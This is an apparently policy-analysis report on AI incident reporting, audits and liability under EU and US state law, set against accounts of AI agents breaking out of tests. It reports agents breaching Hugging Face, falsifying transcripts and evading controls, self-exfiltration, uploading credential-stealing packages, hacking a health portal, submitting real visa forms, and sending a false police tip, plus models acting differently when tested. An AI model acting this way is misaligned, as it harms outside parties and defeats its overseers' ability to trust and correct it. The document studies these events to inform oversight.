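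It is unclear whether EU law obliged OpenAI to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly describe what happened to Hugging Face, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no serious incident to report. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models, whose rules they added after the release of ChatGPT.

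The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, does the same and gives signatories five days to report such a breach. The guidelines give as examples cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since a model can evidently exfiltrate itself. Neither document binds a court, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

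Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, while the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Because an incident counts if a model leads to it "directly or indirectly", Bastians and Herbosch conclude that Sol's involvement made the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part.

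This reading fits the purpose of the duty, but a company's lawyers could contest every step. If the internal model had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

Under California's SB 53, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control did not apply because no one was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The deception category fits more closely, because the agents had falsified transcripts and evaded controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. It is also unclear whether training the internal model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model.

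### Incidents that came to light later

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and it became known only after the Hugging Face breach.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The government learned of the breach in September. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Information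 Age reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI in response.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic failure. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

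The table applies the rules to these events. The last column shows what the October guidance, which is voluntary, would have covered if it had existed at the time.

| Incident | EU duty to report? | California duty to report? | Control incident under the October guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Arguable, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Not clearly; no known death or injury | Probably |
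| Medicare portal, June | Arguable on the same basis; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office | Not clearly; no known death or injury | Probably |
| Hugging Face, July | Probably, on the Commission's reading | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| Visa forms, May and August | Probably not, since the model breached no system | No | Probably |

Fischer and Presta also write that no breakout has clearly met the state laws' definition. According to GovAI, the public has learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked, and the developers themselves.

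The visa forms also show why an incident that does almost no damage can be worth reporting. A model that moves from a practice website to a real one because the practice site fails could do the same with a payment system or a hospital's records. A federal official who received several such reports from different developers would have good reason to ask how they all separate tests from live systems.

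### What the laws leave out

Reporting thresholds that require an injury are the most serious gap. If one breakout in 1,000 injures somebody, and the law requires a report only after an injury, about 1,000 breakouts will happen, on average, for each one a developer must report. The regulator would learn of the danger from an injury, which is what reporting is supposed to prevent.

In the earlier bank example, nobody lost money in the August intrusion, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report. In December, the developer would have had to report the thefts if they exceeded $1 billion, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised theft by a model, including theft of intangible property. On the Commission's reading of EU law, the August intrusion might already have been a serious cybersecurity breach.

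Lawmakers had little guidance when they chose these definitions. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares current US state bills, all of which define catastrophic risk by high casualties or large financial losses. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, but its list still largely excludes events that reveal a danger without causing harm.

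Some models fall outside the rules. The EU Act may not cover an internal model if its developer never puts it on the market. SB 53 covers internal use, but only of models above its computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI expects that more efficient training will soon produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that computing power is the wrong measure for agents, and that the rules should instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model would probably not see the attack, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to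 other companies in the supply chain.

A developer must also notice an incident before it can report it. Hoefer describes a second episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, and California's 15-day deadline runs only from discovery. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for how well they must do so.

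The reports can be very short. A developer in California has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and provide "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York requires the same four things, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. In California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Signatories to the Code of Practice, by contrast, must send further reports until they have resolved a serious incident, but signing is voluntary.

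California also requires large frontier developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal problems that no incident report covers. However, they include only the assessments a developer has chosen to carry out, so a company that examines its internal models less closely will have less to submit.

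There is no guarantee that anyone will investigate an incident further. The Hugging Face breach led to voluntary investigations with useful findings, but GovAI notes that their limited scope left important questions open. The EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand one. Other state agencies have general powers to investigate, but the legislature did not design those powers for this purpose.

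What one developer learns may also not reach the others. SB 53 allows the state to share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. Similarly, United Airlines' 1974 warning to its own pilots did not reach TWA's pilots.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI published its recommendations in September 2026. The Institute for Law & AI drafted amendments to SB 53 after California's governor asked for advice on changing the law. The two organizations propose similar remedies for most of the gaps.

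| Gap | GovAI | Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that require injury | Include near misses. | List events that developers must report whether or not they cause harm, and add near misses. Let the state add new categories by regulation. |
| Models that current laws leave out | Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. | Apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their size or stage. |
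| Incidents nobody notices or can trace | Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. | Require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. |
| Thin reports and missing evidence | Specify what data developers must keep. | Require them to keep evidence for five years and report on risks every quarter. |
| No compulsory investigation | Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. | Let the state compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings. |
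| Lessons that stay within one company | Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons. | Let the state send confidential warnings to other developers and publish anonymised findings. |

The Institute gives first priority to the list of reportable events. The list would cover unauthorized access to unreleased weights, any model that gets around its developer's controls or launches a cyberattack on its own, and any damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can observe each of these, so it could tell whether to report without first deciding whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased." Under this definition the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable on several grounds, and so would the intrusion into the bank's payment system in August.

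The Institute would also have developers report anything else they consider important to public safety, health or national security. This could capture warning signs that no list anticipates, though the state would find it hard to prove that a developer that failed to report an event had considered it important.

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to revise its guidelines in a similar direction. They would make a near miss reportable if it shows that a model poses a materially greater systemic risk than before, and would extend the reporting duty to other serious dangers, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. They would also cover models used only internally that have a substantial effect within the EU, but they are unsure whether the Act allows this. Revising the guidelines would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would leave the same doubt about whether a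 court would accept the Commission's reading.

The proposals on evidence may matter as much as the wider definitions. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI illustrate this concern. An investigator who relies on an agent's account of its own actions may reconstruct events that did not happen. The October federal guidance therefore recommends that developers keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and that they analyze root causes and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

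CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents in 2024, before the incidents described here. It also proposed letting members of the public file reports. California has adopted the public reporting proposal, so a victim such as Hugging Face can report an incident itself, but the state does not have to review these reports. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports less burdensome to file. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

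### Burden, volume and secrecy

Companies have resisted the stricter versions of these laws. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those closer to what developers already did became law. Companies object partly to the number of different rules. A developer whose model causes a serious incident in 2027 may have to work out four definitions and several deadlines while still trying to contain the damage. California lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a sufficiently strict federal standard in place of its own, and New York's new office can do the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Congress has not set one. A pending federal bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

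Each report is unlikely to be a large expense for these companies. NHTSA's estimate of reporting costs for driverless cars works out at about $260 a crash. A proper account of what hundreds of agents did would cost far more, but the developer needs to do most of that work anyway to fix the problem. The cost would be harder to justify for small companies and volunteers if lawmakers extended the duty along the supply chain, as Matias and Zhang propose.

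Over-reporting is a more serious concern, particularly if every circumvention of a control becomes reportable. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and an agent gets around a control in one task out of 100,000. That developer would file about 3,650 reports a year, and ten such developers would file 36,500. Spending two hours on each report would take about 40 full-time officials, and a report about something like the Hugging Face breach could sit unread among thousands of trivial ones.

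Lawmakers could reduce this problem without returning to a threshold of death or injury. NHTSA requires quick individual reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of minor ones. A similar rule for AI could require a report within days when an agent enters somebody else's system or falsifies records, and regular totals for failures that never leave the test environment. Officials could also learn from the totals how often such failures happen, which they cannot learn from individual reports unless developers state how much they use their agents.

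Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, list how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Wider reporting is a relatively easy way to address that dilemma because nobody has to decide in advance which safeguards are best.

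Secrecy is reasonable partly because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet. California's legislature found that publishing such details could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and claimants cannot read the reports. But California's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may not show which developer had the most incidents or whether it fixed them, and it will contain very little if few events meet the threshold.

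The Institute's proposal for confidential warnings and anonymised findings would let other developers learn from an incident without exposing the details to attackers, but it would help the public less. Article 78(5) of the EU Act allows regulators to exchange some confidential information with authorities abroad, so US officials could eventually learn of an incident reported to EU regulators even when state law does not require a report.

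### California's next steps and the EU's inquiries

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover various kinds of loss of control.

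Newsom released the recommendations two days after that deadline. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The summary gives no new threshold, and the existing one remains in force until the legislature changes it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

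The EU is testing its existing law instead. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

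The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although some accounts describe these requests as an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

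The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both breaches happened during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument and a court rejects it, developers would have less reason to report the next breakout from a test to the AI Office, unless lawmakers changed the Act.

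## Audits, inspections and orders to correct

An incident report reaches a regulator only after something has gone wrong. To make developers take precautions earlier, a law can require the precautions, send someone to check, and fine companies that fall short. As with reporting an incident, a company that weighs only money will comply if

*c ≤ p · F*,

where *c* is the extra cost of complying (after subtracting any damages the company expects to avoid), *p* is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, and *F* is the penalty. The company owes the penalty whether or not a disaster ever happens, so the incentive does not depend on a lawsuit that may be many years away.

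For the developer with $5 billion in assets, the comprehensive safety regime costs $145 million more than the basic one it prefers, after counting expected damages. If the law required the comprehensive regime and fined violators $1 million, the developer would keep the basic regime even if detection were certain. A fine of 3 per cent of a $10 billion turnover would be $300 million, and the developer would comply if it put the chance of detection at 48 per cent or more. It could pay that fine in full, so its limited assets would not weaken the deterrent. This is an illustration, because no current law prescribes such a regime.

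A less demanding duty would be much easier to enforce. The advanced regime costs the developer only $15 million more than the basic one, so a 5 per cent chance of the $300 million fine would be enough. However, the remaining risk would be 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The chance of detection depends on the auditor as well as the number of visits. Suppose an auditor comes every year and notices a shortfall 60 per cent of the time. The expected fine is $180 million, so the developer complies. But if the auditor hopes to be rehired and doesn't report a third of the shortfalls it notices, the chance of detection drops to 40 per cent and the expected fine to $120 million, and the developer goes back to the basic regime.

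### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident. Injuries would probably fall afterwards even without a visit, since a bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so comparing injuries before and after a visit is misleading. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency chose at random, as it did for some of its visits. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces in hazardous industries with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

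Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

This is strong evidence that a visit reduces ordinary injuries. Both groups faced the same chance of a visit, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the threat of inspection, which is what matters in the compliance condition. The benefit of having inspectors could therefore be larger than 9.4 per cent.

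The study is also too small to show whether inspections prevent disasters. If one workplace in 1,000 had a fatal explosion each year, and inspections reduced that risk by the same 9.4 per cent, researchers would expect about two explosions among 409 workplaces over five years, with or without inspections. Inspections may have reduced the risk of explosions too, but only if the precautions that prevent cuts and falls also prevent explosions, or if inspectors checked for both kinds of hazard.

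### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, where auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated some measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

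Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

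The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements. Together, the changes made auditors more honest, and plants became cleaner once their auditors reported truthfully.

The main problem in Gujarat was dishonesty, because the auditors already knew how to measure smoke. An AI auditor may be honest and still not know how to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The Gujarat auditors also measured the harm itself, whereas an auditor assessing the risk of a rare, severe failure has to examine precautions and warning signs.

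More inspections do not help much if penalties do not follow. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment, run alongside the first, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator mostly punished extreme violations, and the extra random visits found fewer of these than the visits that officials chose.

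### Enforcement powers in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks these rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

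An order to leave the market could cost a developer more than the fine. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, a quarter of it from the EU, would lose about $208 million in revenue for each month of exclusion. But the Commission had not used these powers against a frontier developer by early December 2026, so developers have little basis for estimating how likely the Commission is to detect and punish a violation.

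The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. CSIS explains that the Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to another already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could apply often.

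California's SB 53 relies on much smaller penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this limit applies even when a violation causes a catastrophe. The state would have to prove 145 violations to match the cost in the example. Schwarcz and Wolff still support the law because its reports can help governments and insurers learn which safeguards work.

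California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. According to CSIS, lawmakers added an audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement before the governor signed it. Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a federal bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest of them, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed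 verification organisation to assess them continuously.

OpenAI endorsed the bill in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but the bill had not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the full House.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would replace state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including Illinois's audit requirement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns of a gap if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works. Khan was analysing a similar proposal that OpenAI published in June, and noted that it depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, and as introduced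 it provided no money for the office that would run the system.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some developers already voluntarily let outsiders examine their safety work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models.

In October 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic's argument that catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act on aims their developer did not intend) was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about its models as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted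 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had left out something important. The public version omitted examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it did neither.

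METR had already begun separate work with much deeper access when this review appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The update presents this access as a way to hold the company to account for work it cannot fully publish because some details would help criminals or competitors.

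The first results of this access came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning on this subject because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say how far they depended on redacted material.

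Khan suggests addressing this kind of secrecy by giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy. Officials could then judge whether the redactions were justified without revealing the details to competitors.

Preparing for outside scrutiny has also led a developer to find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff noticed in August, while gathering records that METR had not yet examined, that the search had skipped some tests with internet access. The skipped records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million records, examined the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

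### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A voluntary auditor depends on the permission of the company it audits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR.

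Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

METR's record partly addresses the concern that auditors will try to please their hosts. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. An auditor that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to have published this, or the criticisms in October. But companies that agree to an audit may be more willing than others to hear criticism. A pilot study early in 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under terms that allowed a company to leave without the public finding out, so a company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn.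 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Gujarat's experience suggests a better arrangement, in which developers pay into a common fund and a public body assigns the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have each developer hire its own verification organisation, as plants in Gujarat did under the ordinary system. An organisation that lied would risk losing its licence, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether auditors remain independent, but auditors would still have an interest in keeping their clients.

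Assigning auditors at random would also be harder for AI than for factories. Only a few organisations are qualified, and the largest developers number about five, so most auditors would soon have worked with most developers. Khan suggests that at this scale the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry.

### What an audit can test

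An audit can become a formality. Khan observes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily and one with an ambitious framework could fail. Cyber insurers' questionnaires had a similar weakness, and Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI developers would adopt symbolic safeguards that protect them in court without making their systems safer.

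However, an auditor can use even a crude checklist to find a missing precaution, such as a test the company never ran. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison in which only three of seven AI companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The auditor can also test a safeguard instead of reading about it. In the earlier bank example, the developer's monitoring had to pick out a few odd log-ins among millions of sessions. An auditor could plant ten similar sessions and see how many the monitor caught. If the monitor misses 30 per cent of such events, there is a more than 97 per cent chance that it would miss at least one of the ten and so reveal the weakness. Regular tests can also find faults sooner. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk report, notes that Anthropic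 disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed for eleven months. Outsiders who sent the filters dangerous requests every quarter could have found the gap within three months, if some of the requests fell into it.

Other risks have no agreed test. Khan's examples are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which are among the most serious dangers audits would need to cover. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. An audit that finds nothing wrong in these areas is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Audits would be more useful if they stated what they could not test instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

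Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made when decisions are taken and truly independent checks. An auditor who arrives a year after a decision may find only the company's later explanation of it. This is a good reason to require developers to record, before they release a model, why they judged it safe.

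Regulators generally know less than developers about how a model works, and Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. If officials required one specific technique, they might choose badly and discourage developers from using a better one. They can reduce this risk by setting a target, such as detecting a certain share of planted attacks, and leaving the method to the developer. But governments have some knowledge that developers lack. Khan mentions classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, although officials would still need access to models, as well as staff who understand them.

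A regulator without enough staff can lose all its influence. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal body would have to evaluate models before release but could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if the body missed its deadline.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

An audit prevents harm only if someone then corrects the fault. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, cut off the model's internet access, go back to an older version or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user at once. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each day. The chance of a disaster before the developer withdraws the model is 0.3 per cent if withdrawal takes three days and 8.6 per cent if it takes 90 days.

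A developer cannot withdraw published weights. It can only release a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one. If 50,000 organisations had the model and 95 per cent of them switched to the corrected version, 2,500 would still have the faulty one. Anyone who wanted to exploit the fault would have a reason not to switch. Audits of these models therefore have to take place before publication to have much effect. Similarly, if someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer cannot correct the stolen copy.

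Withdrawing a widely used model can cause harm because hospitals and businesses may depend on it, so a regulator may hesitate to order a withdrawal on uncertain evidence. A narrower order, such as one to stop agents from making payments, disrupts users less and is therefore easier to justify early. The regulator then has to check that the repair worked, as NHTSA did after Tesla's Autopilot recall. A model retrained to stop a dangerous behaviour may have learned only to avoid it during tests.

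Laws differ on when officials can order a change. CSIS reports that California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It found no such provision in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it, even if no harm has occurred yet.

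The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one used only inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, which would exceed the $145 million in the earlier example after 15 days. But an imminent catastrophic risk is a high threshold. In the bank example, the Secretary could hardly have found one in August, when a clerk had cancelled several transfers and nothing else had happened. The Secretary could easily have made the finding by December, but the accounts would already have been empty.

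Developers disagree about how much power to give the government. Khan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which officials could block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. The company's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, seemed less forceful to some readers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He also relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, who thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model's development or release.

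## How liability and continuing duties help or hinder each other

Auditors, regulators and claimants rely largely on records that the developer creates. A developer that expects claimants to use those records against it may create fewer of them.

Liability can discourage companies from testing their products for dangers and recording the results, which Ramakrishnan considers one of its most serious drawbacks. Those records may help a company show a jury that it took care. But they can also help a claimant prove causation, or show that the company knew of the danger and so expose it to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products face similar pressures, but regulators often push them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks.

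Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $1 million investigation would find the flaw if it existed, and a $2 million repair would then cut the chance of harm to 1 per cent. Without the investigation, the expected harm is $2.5 million. With it, the expected total cost is $1.7 million ($1 million for the investigation, $200,000 for the possible repair and $500,000 of remaining harm), so society is better off if the developer investigates.

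The developer may prefer not to investigate. If it doesn't, and victims have a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects to pay $1.75 million. Suppose the investigators' report would make victims certain to win and lead juries to add punitive damages equal to the compensation. Investigating would then cost the developer $2.2 million in total, so it would choose not to. If juries instead took the report as evidence that the developer had been diligent, and the victims' chance of winning fell to 40 per cent, investigating would cost $1.4 million and the developer would do it.

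Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of blame would still lead to larger awards. Ramakrishnan thinks it could make one part of the problem worse. Victims of a cyberattack often cannot trace it to a model with published weights, so under either rule a developer has a reason to publish weights, even though this form of release is riskier. Under negligence, a jury may hold that choice against the developer, but strict liability has no such deterrent.

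A duty to report known problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol left the market after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. Kesselheim and Avorn (2007), in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks*, quote a company memo about giving bad news to the FDA: "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". By 1999, Bayer had received reports suggesting that a dangerous muscle reaction was ten times as common with Baycol as with similar drugs, but it did not process all of the reports.

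### What lawsuits have uncovered

Lawsuits brought the Bayer memo to light. They also exposed an ignition switch defect that General Motors (GM) had failed to report for years. The key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while someone was driving, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags.

*Recalling the Lawyers* (Bell, 2016) describes how a GM engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved the switch although it failed the company's own specifications. A 2004 report identified the switch as the cause of stalling, but GM staff classed the stalls as a moderate problem, not a safety one. They later decided that there was no "acceptable business case" for a repair. Car makers must notify NHTSA within five working days of discovering a safety defect, but this duty did little good while GM denied that the defect affected safety. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stiffer switch without changing the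 part number. Investigators of airbag failures then ruled out the switch because newer cars that seemed to have the same part did not have the problem.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in March 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt went into a spin in Georgia. Her parents sued, and their lawyer obtained documents showing that GM engineers had known for years that the key could slip. An expert he hired discovered a secret change to the switch. *Georgia lawsuit still causing trouble for GM* (Krisher, 2014) reports that a lawyer representing GM called this a "bombshell". GM settled for $5 million in autumn 2013. The following February, it began a recall that grew to about 2.6 million cars. Claims Journal's *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit* (2014) credits the case with helping to trigger the recall. According to Bell, the defect caused about 124 deaths and 274 injuries.

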